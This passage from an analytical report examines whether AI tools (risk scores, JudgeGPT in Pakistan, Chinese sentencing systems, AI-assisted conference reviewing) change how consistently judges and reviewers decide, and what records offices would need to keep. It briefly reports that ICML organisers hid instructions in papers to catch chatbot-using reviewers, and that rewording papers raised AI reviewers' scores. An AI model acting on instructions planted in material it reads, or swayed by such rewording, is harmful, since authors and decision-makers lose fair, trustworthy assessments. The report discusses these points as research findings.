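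By the same reasoning, a large average effect need not bring judges closer together. In an example with two more judges, the second fears blame twice as much as the first, and the third a little over half as much, at 60 units. Before the recommendation, the second judge's expected blame is 20 and the third's is 6, so the first two judges demand money and the third does not. If the recommendation cuts everyone's blame by 30 per cent, the first judge stops demanding money, but the second, whose expected blame falls only to 14, still demands it. The share of lenient decisions rises from one in three to two in three, but two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree both before and after.

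Albright's main estimates are averages of this kind. They show that advice changes decisions even when it contains no new information, but they do not measure whether it made Kentucky's judges more consistent with one another. An office that adopts a scoring tool should therefore treat the score and the recommendation as separate parts, because either could change consistency.

### A randomised trial with one judge

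Dane County ran what Imai and colleagues describe as the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judicial decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts only if the case number was even. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

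The analysis by Imai and colleagues covers 1,891 first arrests from the first year. The judge released 705 of the 948 defendants in the PSA group (74.4 per cent) on a signed promise to return, without cash bail, and 705 of the 943 in the other group (74.8 per cent). Although the overall rates were similar, the judge seemed more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores when given the PSA, which does not use sex as a factor.

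Griffin, Danser and colleagues report in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report* that decisions in the trial moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations, with no matching change in new crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put compliance with the recommendations at 70 per cent in the PSA group, but a compliance rate alone does not measure reliance.

Unlike the other studies, the trial randomized access to a tool. But its data come from one judge, so they cannot show whether the PSA reduced differences between judges. The judge also never decided the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether the PSA made that judge's own decisions more consistent.

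If several judges had shared the cases, the same odd-even rule would have shown whether the PSA brought their release rates closer together. For example, if ten judges had shared the 1,891 cases, each would have decided about 95 with the PSA and 95 without it. Chance alone would give their release rates a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points in each group, so with one year's cases the court could have detected only a fairly large change in the spread. The full 30 months would have given a better estimate.

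The end of the randomized trial left no comparison group without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Clark-Bernhardt's memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody.

### The missing comparison between judges

No known study compares how much judges differed from one another before and after their court adopted a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report none in their review, which mainly covers research published between 2010 and 2025. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how responses vary from one judge to another. They mostly discuss average outcomes, such as rates of detention, reoffending and error. Imai and colleagues cite a related experiment in Philadelphia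 in the 1980s, which tested how bail guidelines affected judges' decisions.

Kentucky's records could support a first attempt. Albright's data identify the judge in each case, and high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, provide a comparison group. A researcher could calculate each judge's rate of release without money bail before and after June 2011, remove the variation between judges that chance explains, and check whether the remaining variation shrank more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones.

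However, the period before the recommendation covers less than 12 of the 119 weeks in the data, or about 13,000 decisions if cases arrived at a steady rate. If 100 judges shared these equally, each would have about 130, and chance alone would give their rates a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. High-risk defendants make up only a tenth of cases, so each judge's rate for them would be much less certain.

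Even a clear result would apply only to level noise, because Kentucky's records contain one judge's decision per case. To measure other kinds of noise, the court would have to send a random sample of defendants' files to a second judge.

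## Generative AI in courts and peer review

Courts and scientific conferences already use generative AI (software that writes text on request) on a large scale. A chatbot's advice depends on what each user types, whereas a risk score is the same for every judge who looks it up.

### A randomised trial in Pakistan's courts

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a chatbot called JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges in 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. They assigned the judges at random, within groups of similar age from the same province, to one of three conditions:

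- **Targeted training:** 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it for legal research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its answers.
- **Generic training:** 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- **No tool:** 182 judges took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT.

The groups differ in size because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, wanted more judges to take the targeted course. The judges assigned to that course started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025. The other two groups started in February 2025.

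JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and draws on a library of 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. It turns a judge's question into search terms, ranks passages from the library by how well their words match, and gives the ten best to the model along with the question. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open. The model receives the same hidden instructions with every judge's question, and nobody can edit them. This removes one source of variation that Jang and colleagues found among simulated patent examiners. But because the search matches keywords, a judge who asks about "default in rent" may get different precedents from a colleague who asks about "eviction for non-payment". Yao and colleagues' refund experiments suggest that such differences can change the advice in close cases.

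Training greatly increased use. Judges with the targeted course logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts among judges who had JudgeGPT but only the generic course. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of judges without JudgeGPT said that they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and the share was about 13 points higher in the targeted group. The trial therefore compares judges who had the court's own tool with judges who often used other generative AI tools.

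Courts resolved more cases where more judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course. Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined in the first wave. They estimate that a district with the median share, 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024, a rise of 6.3 per cent over the average district. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent.

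This effect on output is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 per cent, each of them must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases, unless their colleagues also sped up. Yet judges given the targeted course logged in only once or twice a week on average. The paper's summary statistics also list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, which cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling error, but the estimate depends on that variable.

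To study the quality of decisions, Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the courses. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges who took the targeted course and 42 per cent for judges without the tool. The comparison covers only 259 judges, and the difference could be due to chance. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers also read 90 of the pairs and, leaving out ties, agreed on which opinion was better only 73 per cent of the time.

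### What the Pakistani data could show about consistency

Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether judges' decisions became more alike. Judges can become more or less consistent with one another while their court resolves more cases with no increase in appeals.

The chat logs give some reason to expect uneven effects. Mehmood and colleagues used a model to classify the conversations of 805 judges by what the judge wanted. The average judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as deciding the outcome, supplying the reasoning or drafting the opinion with little guidance, in 18 per cent of conversations, but this share ranged from none to all, with a standard deviation of 21 points between judges. Some of this spread comes from judges who held only a few conversations. If the rest reflects lasting habits, JudgeGPT may have shaped some judges' decisions much more than others',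 and uneven reliance can increase noise even when the advice is consistent.

The opinions are the most direct evidence of what judges decided. A researcher could record each outcome and check whether judges treated similar disputes more consistently after the courses, and whether the change was larger among judges with JudgeGPT. But the 1,559 judges submitted 4,000 opinions, fewer than three each on average, which is far too few to estimate any judge's leniency. The judges also chose which opinions to submit, and may have chosen their best or most conventional work.

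Researchers could use the chat logs to check how consistent the advice was. They could compare the answers different judges received on the same legal point, or send the stored questions to the model again and measure variation between runs. Neither method would show what the judges did with the advice, and the official court records cannot help because they count cases by district and do not identify the judge.

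A small addition to the trial would have measured disagreement directly. The follow-up survey reached 870 judges with the targeted course, 95 with the generic course and 105 without the tool. Asking all of them to sentence the same invented defendant would have made the survey a noise audit with access to AI assigned at random. If sentences follow a bell curve, comparing the 870 judges who had the targeted course with the 105 without the tool would usually detect a fall of about a fifth in the standard deviation. The judges with JudgeGPT would have to write their own questions for it.

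### Similar judgments for similar cases in China

One explicit aim of technology in China's courts is to make judgments more consistent. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, explains that the Supreme People's Court promoted the principle in the title in its reforms of 2014 to 2017. Under this principle, a judge should apply the same criteria as in similar cases already decided by the same court or a higher court, or in other cases that serve as guidance. The Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases before ruling and expected AI to make these searches practical.

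The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes one kind of similar-case tool, used in some courts. A judge in a drunk-driving case selects facts from a list, such as the alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in past cases with those facts. The judge is free to ignore it. Judges who select the same facts see the same average, but their averages may differ if one counts a scratched bumper as damage and another does not.

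Shanghai's High People's Court developed the 206 system with the technology company iFlytek, partly to reduce wrong decisions caused by differences between the officials who handle cases. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin describe a model that is trained on past verdicts and considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. It finds similar cases and predicts a sentence. Prosecutors may show this prediction to a defendant when they negotiate a guilty plea, but defence lawyers have no access to the system.

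Wu and Lin studied data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those recommended without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 per cent less time. Wu and Lin write that the system appears to make sentencing more consistent, but their figures measure speed and acceptance, not differences between judges.

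The higher acceptance rate could have several causes. The AI may have moved prosecutors' recommendations closer to what judges usually impose, which would be a real gain in agreement. Judges may have deferred to a recommended sentence because it came from a computer, or consulted the same system and got the same answer. Prosecutors may have used AI more often in routine cases, where judges would have accepted the recommendation anyway. Whichever explanation is right, we still wouldn't know whether two judges would give the same defendant the same sentence.

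From interviews and observation, Wu and Lin also became concerned that prosecutors who see the system's number first find it hard to depart from it, even when the case calls for a different sentence. This anchoring would make recommendations more uniform, but it would also carry any harshness in past verdicts into new ones. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If the system also stored these opinions, a court could measure how far each judge moved towards the advice.

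The most direct attempt to control disparity is a platform in Jiangsu province. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it reads the case file, predicts a sentence, compares it with the sentence the judge intends or imposes, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. If the prediction is 20 months and the threshold is 20 per cent, a sentence between 16 and 24 months passes without a warning, and a judge who would have given 30 months may choose 24 to avoid one. This reduces the spread, but sentences could cluster at the edges of the permitted range.

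The court could also use the same records to measure noise. If it assigned comparable cases to its judges, each judge's average departure from the prediction, corrected for chance, would show how severe that judge is. But the remaining scatter would reflect both pattern noise and relevant facts that the prediction leaves out. The court would also need comparable cases from judges who received no warnings to learn whether the platform had any effect.

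### Shenzhen's language model and its official results

Shenzhen, in southern China, has gone furthest with language models. In 2024 its Intermediate People's Court launched a system that adds the court's own software to the Supreme People's Court's AI model. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that the system now covers 85 procedures, including filing, review, hearings and document preparation, and that courts in dozens more cities will adopt it.

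The court says that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (about 50 per cent) more than the year before. This is an official claim with no comparison group, and the number of cases per judge also depends on how many claims people file and how many judges the city employs. Hainan province's High People's Court has announced that AI enables its judges to produce judgments in half the time.

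These results measure speed, which may make decisions more or less consistent. Norris found that heavy workloads made Canadian refugee judges less consistent in their first five years on the bench. Shenzhen's judges may be no busier than before, despite their larger caseloads, if the AI does enough of the routine work. Otherwise, they have less time for each file and more reason to adopt a draft without checking it. The court's caseload figures don't show which is happening.

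### Separate systems and regional differences

China's courts use different software. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists iFlytek systems in several provinces and others that local courts developed, and notes that some courts are better equipped than others. Training is mostly optional and varies by region. Under the principle of similar judgments, judges also look first to decisions from their own court and the courts above it. Judges within a province could therefore agree more with each other while differing more from judges in other provinces.

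Suppose two provinces handle equal numbers of similar cases. Within each province, judges' sentences for the same case have a standard deviation of 6 months, and the provinces' average sentences differ by 2 months. Each province's average lies 1 month from the overall average, so the total variance is 6² + 1², or 37. Each province then introduces its own AI system. The standard deviation within each province falls to 3 months, but the gap between the averages grows to 8 months, so the total variance falls to 3² + 4², or 25.

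In this example total noise has fallen, but differences between provinces now account for 64 per cent of the variance, up from 3 per cent. A provincial court that checked only its own judges would find them much more consistent. If the gap between provinces grew beyond about 10.6 months, total noise would be higher than before the systems were introduced.

If each province's system learned only from local verdicts and reproduced them exactly, the gap between provinces would stay at 2 months. It could grow if the systems counted different facts or used different warning thresholds, or shrink if many courts adopted the same model, which is possible now that Shenzhen's system is spreading. But a shared model that searched local databases could still give different advice in different places. Researchers could check whether the systems differ by entering the same case files into each one and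 comparing the predicted sentences, without involving any judges.

### AI-assisted reviews at a 2024 conference

In peer review, researchers can compare several people's separate judgments of the same submission, which they can seldom do in courts. Peer review also provides early evidence that a reviewer's use of AI can affect the outcome. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined all 7,404 submissions and 28,028 reviews from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers.

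Russo Latona and colleagues identified AI-assisted reviews with GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It flagged 4,887 of the 2024 reviews, or 17.4 per cent. To measure how often it flags human writing by mistake, they also ran it on reviews from before ChatGPT was available, and it flagged 1.7 per cent of them. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8 per cent of the 2024 reviews. About half of the submissions had at least one flagged review.

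Russo Latona and colleagues first compared reviews of the same paper, because papers with AI-assisted reviews may have been better than the others. They took 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones. For each paper, they set one human review aside as a rough guide to the paper's quality and compared the AI-assisted score with the other human score, repeating this for every possible combination. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI-assisted score was 0.14 points higher on average. When two reviews of a paper had different scores and only one was AI-assisted, the AI-assisted review had the higher score 53.4 per cent of the time.

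A small rise in scores might not change any decisions, so the researchers also compared acceptance rates between matched papers. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, they looked for papers with the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores apart from one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 could match a paper with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. They then chose the match with the most similar abstract and reviews, which gave 2,580 pairs.

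Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The effect was clearest among borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6. The conference accepted 73.6 per cent of these papers when all their reviews were human, and 4.9 percentage points more when one was AI-assisted.

This is tool-dependent variance if the AI caused the difference. Authors cannot choose whether a reviewer uses a chatbot, so two equally good papers with the same human scores would have different chances of acceptance for a reason unrelated to their merits. If every reviewer had used AI in the same way, every paper would have received the same boost, and the effect would have been bias rather than noise.

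The boost to acceptance from an AI-assisted review was small compared with the noise already in peer review. If two sets of reviewers were chosen independently for a paper, only one set would include an AI-assisted review about half the time, and the paper's chance of acceptance would then differ between the sets by about 3 percentage points. By comparison, the two committees in the NeurIPS experiments disagreed on 23 to 26 per cent of papers. But the average boost could hide larger effects in opposite directions.

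The matching also cannot rule out that reviewers who used AI were already more lenient, in which case the difference would be ordinary level noise that would have existed without the tool. The result for borderline papers is fragile. Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that the effect might no longer be statistically significant if a hidden difference gave one paper in a pair as little as a 52 per cent chance of being the one with the AI-assisted review.

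### How detection errors matter

Russo Latona and colleagues corrected their estimate of AI use for human reviews that GPTZero wrongly flagged, but they had no way to count the AI-assisted reviews it missed. Their estimate of 15.8 per cent is therefore a minimum.

Both mistakes also affect the comparison of scores, because each puts some reviews in the wrong group. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by

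1 − (share of flagged reviews that are human) − (share of unflagged reviews that are AI-assisted)

About 1.7 per cent of 28,028 reviews is 476, so roughly a tenth of the flagged reviews were probably written without AI. If AI-assisted reviews also made up 15 per cent of the unflagged ones, the measured difference would be 75 per cent of the true one, and a measured 0.14 points would mean a true difference of about 0.19.

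However, the mistakes may be related to the scores. Flagged reviews often contain words like "commendable" and "excels". If the program tends to flag human-written reviews that praise papers in stock phrases, the flagged group will have higher scores even if AI has no effect on reviewers' judgment. Researchers could test this with the 831 reviews that GPTZero flagged from 2018 to 2023, before reviewers could have used ChatGPT. If those reviews also gave higher scores than other reviews of the same papers, part of the 2024 difference would come from the detector.

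### Later conference experiments

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector classed 21 per cent of them as wholly AI-generated. These reviews resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did, even when they discussed different papers.

In a separate simulation, Baumann and colleagues had AI programs review 60 of the papers. The AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than the human reviews, but their scores were much higher. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. The 1.2-point gap between the two AI tools is level noise, and it is more than eight times the gap between AI-assisted and human reviews in 2024. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

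If one of a paper's four reviewers copied the typical GPT score and the other three gave the average human score, the paper's average would rise from 4.3 to about 5.05. This simulation shows only the possible effect of copying at the conference, because real reviewers may adjust a score before they submit it. Authors can also exploit AI reviewers. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without adding scientific content, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points.

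They also found that, among 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, human scores predicted ICLR 2026's decisions better than AI scores did. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Most reviews were human, so the human average usually included more scores, and an average of three scores predicts better than a single one. The committee members who made the decisions had also read the human reviews, which probably influenced them.

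Other conferences have openly used AI in reviewing. Baumann and colleagues summarise a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27 per cent of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. AAAI 2026 published fully AI-generated reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but judged them more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

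The strongest later test of AI use by reviewers took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

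The two policies produced almost the same results on average. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under one and 26.5 per cent under the other, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer when reviewers could use AI. The 2024 study tested something different, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews that a detector had classed as AI-assisted or human, whatever the reviewer had used AI for. Kim and colleagues compared policies on AI use, which many reviewers broke.

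In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it did not allow. A detector classed only 52.2 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0 per cent under the permissive policy, though it may have flagged some reviews that people wrote themselves. The two groups' use of AI therefore differed less than their policies did, which makes any effect harder to detect. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who gave them to a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues report that this method found violations in about 1 per cent of all reviews, far fewer than the survey suggests.

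As with Virginia's sentencing figures, similar averages do not show whether reviewers were equally consistent under the two policies.

### Which setting can measure variance

The three settings differ in how far they meet the requirements of a trial that measures disagreement:

| | Pakistan's trial | China's courts | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random access to AI | Yes, for judges | Not in the comparisons described here | Random policies on AI use |
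| Several people judge the same case | No | A judge reviews the prosecutor's recommendation | Several reviewers score each paper |
| Decisions linked to individuals | Opinions that judges handed in | Jiangsu's platform compares predicted and actual sentences | Scores from every reviewer |

ICML comes closest to the design the question requires. For each policy, researchers could compare the scores that pairs of reviewers gave the same paper before seeing each other's reviews. Half the average squared difference between the two scores measures the variance between reviewers. If it were 1.0 under the ban and 0.75 under the permissive policy, AI assistance would have cut that variance by a quarter, even if the average score had not changed.

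This would measure disagreement between reviewers but not between conference decisions, because one committee makes the final decision on each paper. To measure disagreement between decisions, the organisers would have to send a random sample of papers under each policy to two committees. NeurIPS has used two committees in this way, but not to compare AI policies. An easier approach is to estimate disagreement from published reviews, as *The Review Lottery* (2026) does for ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each reproduces the 23 per cent disagreement at NeurIPS 2021. Such estimates could reveal a change in disagreement after reviewers began to use ChatGPT, but could not show that AI caused it, because the conference also grew and recruited new reviewers over the same period.

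Results from peer review may not carry over to courts. Reviewers assess quality on a loose scale, and a committee can discount an unusual score. A trial judge applies legal rules and usually decides alone, so one judge's unusual use of a chatbot can determine the outcome of a case.

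## The records an institution would have to keep

Few courts or agencies have kept the records that would show whether AI assistance made their decisions more consistent. In Pakistan, Dane County and Kentucky, for example, the courts never had a second judge decide the same case independently. They could easily have collected these second decisions at the time, but would struggle to obtain them now.

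### The fields

The table lists what an office would record about each case. The minimum set is enough to find out whether access to a tool changed how often two people disagree. The other fields help explain the change.

| Field | Question it answers | Minimum set | Can the office rebuild it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment rule and the people eligible for the case | Did caseloads differ only by chance? | Yes | Only from old rotas and leave records |
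| Reassignments | Did anyone move the case after the draw? | Yes | No, if the system overwrites the first name |
| Decision-maker, as a code | Who is lenient, and who relies on the tool? | Yes | Usually |
| Dates of assignment and decision | Which cases are comparable? | Yes | Usually |
| Case features at assignment | Did people receive similar cases? | No | No, once staff update the file |
| Whether the tool was available | What did access change? | Yes | Sometimes, from access settings |
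| Whether and how often the person opened it | How much did staff use it? | No | No |
| Product, model version and standing instructions | Did the tool change? | Yes | No |
| Prompt and retrieved material | Did wording or past cases change the advice? | No | No |
| Output | What advice did the person see? | No | No, because a new run may differ |
| Provisional judgment before advice | How far did the advice move this person? | No | No |
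| Final decision | What did the claimant receive? | Yes | Yes |
| Second, independent decision (for a sample) | Would a colleague have agreed? | Yes | Partly, without the interviews |
| Reason for an override | Did the person have information that the tool lacked? | No | No |
| Appeal and later outcome | Was the decision right? | No | Usually |

Six of the seven fields outside the minimum set cannot be reconstructed later if they are not recorded at the time. Software can save four of them automatically: a copy of the file as it stood on the day of assignment, a record that someone opened the tool, the prompt and the output. The other two, the provisional judgment and the reason for an override, take staff time, so an office might ask for them in only a random tenth of cases.

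The office needs a record of each case's features as they stood at assignment because decision-makers change the file. Suppose a strict caseworker asks every claimant for extra bank statements and often finds undeclared income, while a lenient colleague never asks. If a researcher uses the finished files and compares only claimants with the same recorded income, much of the difference between the two caseworkers' decisions disappears, even though it came from how they work.

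### One claim, fully recorded

The next table shows an invented claim for a monthly housing payment.

| Field | Entry | Without it, the office could not |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment rule and pool | Rota of 12 caseworkers | compare caseworkers' averages fairly |
| Reassignment | From caseworker 9 to 14, sick leave | check whether staff pass on difficult claims |
| Decision-maker | Caseworker 14 | separate level noise from pattern noise |
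| Dates | Assigned 1 March, decided 11 March | compare the claim with others from the same weeks |
| Features at assignment | Two adults, one child, rent £900, income £1,400 | check that caseworkers drew similar families |
| Tool available | Yes, tool A, by lot | separate the tool's effect from that of the people who choose to use it |
| Tool opened | Twice, on 9 March | see that the caseworker asked again |
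| Version | A 3.2, instructions no. 7 | link a change in advice to an update |
| Prompt and retrieved material | Both questions and three past claims | find out why the two answers differed |
| Output | £240, then £280 | compare the decision with the advice |
| Provisional judgment | £310 | calculate this caseworker's reliance |
| Final decision | £290 | study the claim at all |
| Second decision | Caseworker 3, also with tool A: £250 | measure disagreement about the same family |
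| Reason for departing from the advice | Rent rises in April | recognise a justified difference |
| Appeal | None within six months | look for signs of error |

The tool gave Caseworker 14 two recommendations, the first £70 below the provisional figure and the second £30 below it. The caseworker lowered the figure by £20, so reliance looks like two-thirds measured against the second recommendation but is 29 per cent measured against the first. An office that stored only the last output would overstate how much this caseworker relies on the tool, and would miss the possibility that they asked again because they disliked the first answer.

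The two caseworkers' payments differ by £40. Half the squared difference is 800, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about £28. One claim is too few to estimate the noise, but the average of half the squared difference over several hundred claims estimates its variance. Some of the £40 may be legitimate. If the rules take future rent into account and only caseworker 14 had heard about the April increase, the two were deciding on different facts.

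### Starting before the tool arrives

Several months before an office introduces a tool, it should start having two staff members separately decide each claim in a sample. If staff absorb the tool's standard, a comparison group set up later can't show how they used to decide.

During the same months, the office can run the tool on every claim but hide its recommendations, to learn how often staff reach the same decisions without seeing them. Staff should also report whether they already use a chatbot of their own. More than half of the Pakistani judges without the court's tool did so at least weekly, and an office where staff do the same has no AI-free period left to measure.

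If the tool is already in use, the office can run a noise audit by asking staff to decide, without the tool, files that were closed before it was adopted. This is a weak substitute for a baseline because the files omit whatever the original caseworker learned in person, and the staff who read them have since worked with the tool.

The office needs a comparison group as well as a baseline, because claims, rules and staff change from year to year. After the tool comes into general use, the office could keep deciding a random 5 per cent of claims without it. In an office with 20,000 claims a year, this gives 1,000, slightly more than the 855 or so claims per group, each decided twice, needed to detect a fall in disagreement from 30 to 24 per cent. The office won't know whether these claimants get a worse service, as managers may object, until it has measured the tool. If the tool proves clearly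 better, the office can shrink the group, but it will then be able to detect only larger changes.

The tool could save enough time to make up for the second decisions. Suppose a claim takes 90 minutes to decide. Deciding 855 claims a second time with the tool and 855 without it takes 2,565 hours, the work of about 1.6 caseworkers in an office that employs about 19. If the tool makes the other 95 per cent of claims 10 per cent faster, it saves 2,850 hours a year, more than the second decisions take. The office could therefore include the second decisions in the budget for buying the tool.

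Many agencies also pay supervisors to check a sample of decisions. A supervisor who sees the first decision tends to agree with it. If the office hides that decision, the supervisor makes a second, independent decision on the same case.

### Keeping old versions, and vendors who will not help

An office that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computers can archive a copy, along with the standing instructions and the past cases that the tool searched. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the office cannot keep a copy, and after the vendor retires a version, nobody outside the company can test whether its advice in a particular claim was typical or a stray result.

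A contract can require the vendor to announce updates and to keep each version available for as long as claimants can appeal. If the vendor refuses, the office can set aside 200 closed files and run each one ten times whenever the version number changes. It can repeat this test every month to catch unannounced changes. The office will then know how lenient and how consistent each version was, even after the vendor withdraws it.

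A vendor may also treat its hidden instructions and training data as trade secrets. The test on closed files does not need them, since it uses only the questions and answers. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires an agency without access to a product's code, model or data to test it another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs.

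To know what advice a caseworker read, an office needs the stored output. Rerunning a preserved version of the model shows how it tends to answer, but it may not reproduce the original advice, because a vendor's servers can return different answers to identical requests.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that help authorities decide on benefits or asylum claims and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law.

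The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. So a benefits tool could probably comply without storing the caseworker's question.

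Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the institutions that use a system. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so an office whose vendor holds the logs may have none to keep. Six months is also short for a study of consistency. If an office runs a twelve-month trial and deletes logs as soon as the law allows, half will be gone by the end.

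None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles. The date was moved partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one of them, on quality management.

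The new rules will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the logging duties apply. The duties would apply sooner if regulators treated a routine model update as a significant change, which matters because such updates can change the tool's advice.

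### What US federal rules require

The OMB memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. It presumes that tools used this way for bail, asylum and benefits are high-impact. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it and offer human review or appeal where appropriate. They had 365 days from the memorandum's date, 3 April 2025 (*Memo 25-21*, AGORA AI policy database, 2025), to document this, so the period ended in April 2026. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these minimum practices to an earlier memorandum under President Biden, so the approach has survived a change of government.

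The impact assessment comes closest to providing a baseline, because it must set out the tool's expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. An agency can meet this requirement with figures on cost or customer experience, without examining consistency. The memorandum calls for traceability only "where possible" and does not require agencies to record which decisions a tool influenced.

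Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but a pilot is the easiest time to run a randomized comparison. Pilots should also let the people affected opt in or out when possible, which could bias the comparison if confident claimants opt in and wary ones stay out. The agency can avoid this by asking for consent first and then randomizing among those who agree.

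The phrase "principal basis" is open to dispute for tools that only advise. Under the memorandum, a tool can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably not high-impact. An agency could make the same argument about a tool that drafts recommendations for caseworkers.

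Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), most had to submit theirs by 22 December 2025 and include pilots and retired systems. A researcher can learn from an inventory that an agency uses a tool, but not which cases it was used in.

Whether prompts and outputs are kept depends mostly on public records law. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026), using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. Text that stays on a platform such as ChatGPT may never count as something the agency received. If a caseworker turns on a chatbot's history only as a memory aid, and doesn't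 share it or base any decision on it, the National Archives would probably treat it as a personal file.

Agencies may also keep some AI records only briefly. They can destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the chain, and an agency might classify a chatbot's draft as intermediary as soon as it issues the final letter. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that commercial software is not a record if the agency has not significantly modified it, so records law does not require agencies to keep old versions for re-running.

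The guidance does contain a useful precedent. In its example, an agency requires staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to save their document-search prompts in every case file, because the agency may have to defend the search. An agency that decides benefit claims could adopt the same rule. Australia's principle is broader. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, AI-generated content that agencies create or receive is a government record, and they must manage it as one.

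### Published immigration court data, and the gaps

The OMB memorandum does not bind the federal courts, which belong to the judicial branch, but it does bind the Justice Department, which includes the immigration courts. The immigration courts also publish unusually detailed case data, which identify the judge and court and give hearing dates, the applicant's nationality, the decision and any appeal. Researchers can use these data to calculate each judge's leniency and compare judges within a court and period, as Fischman did for New York.

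The table compares these sources with the fields an office would need.

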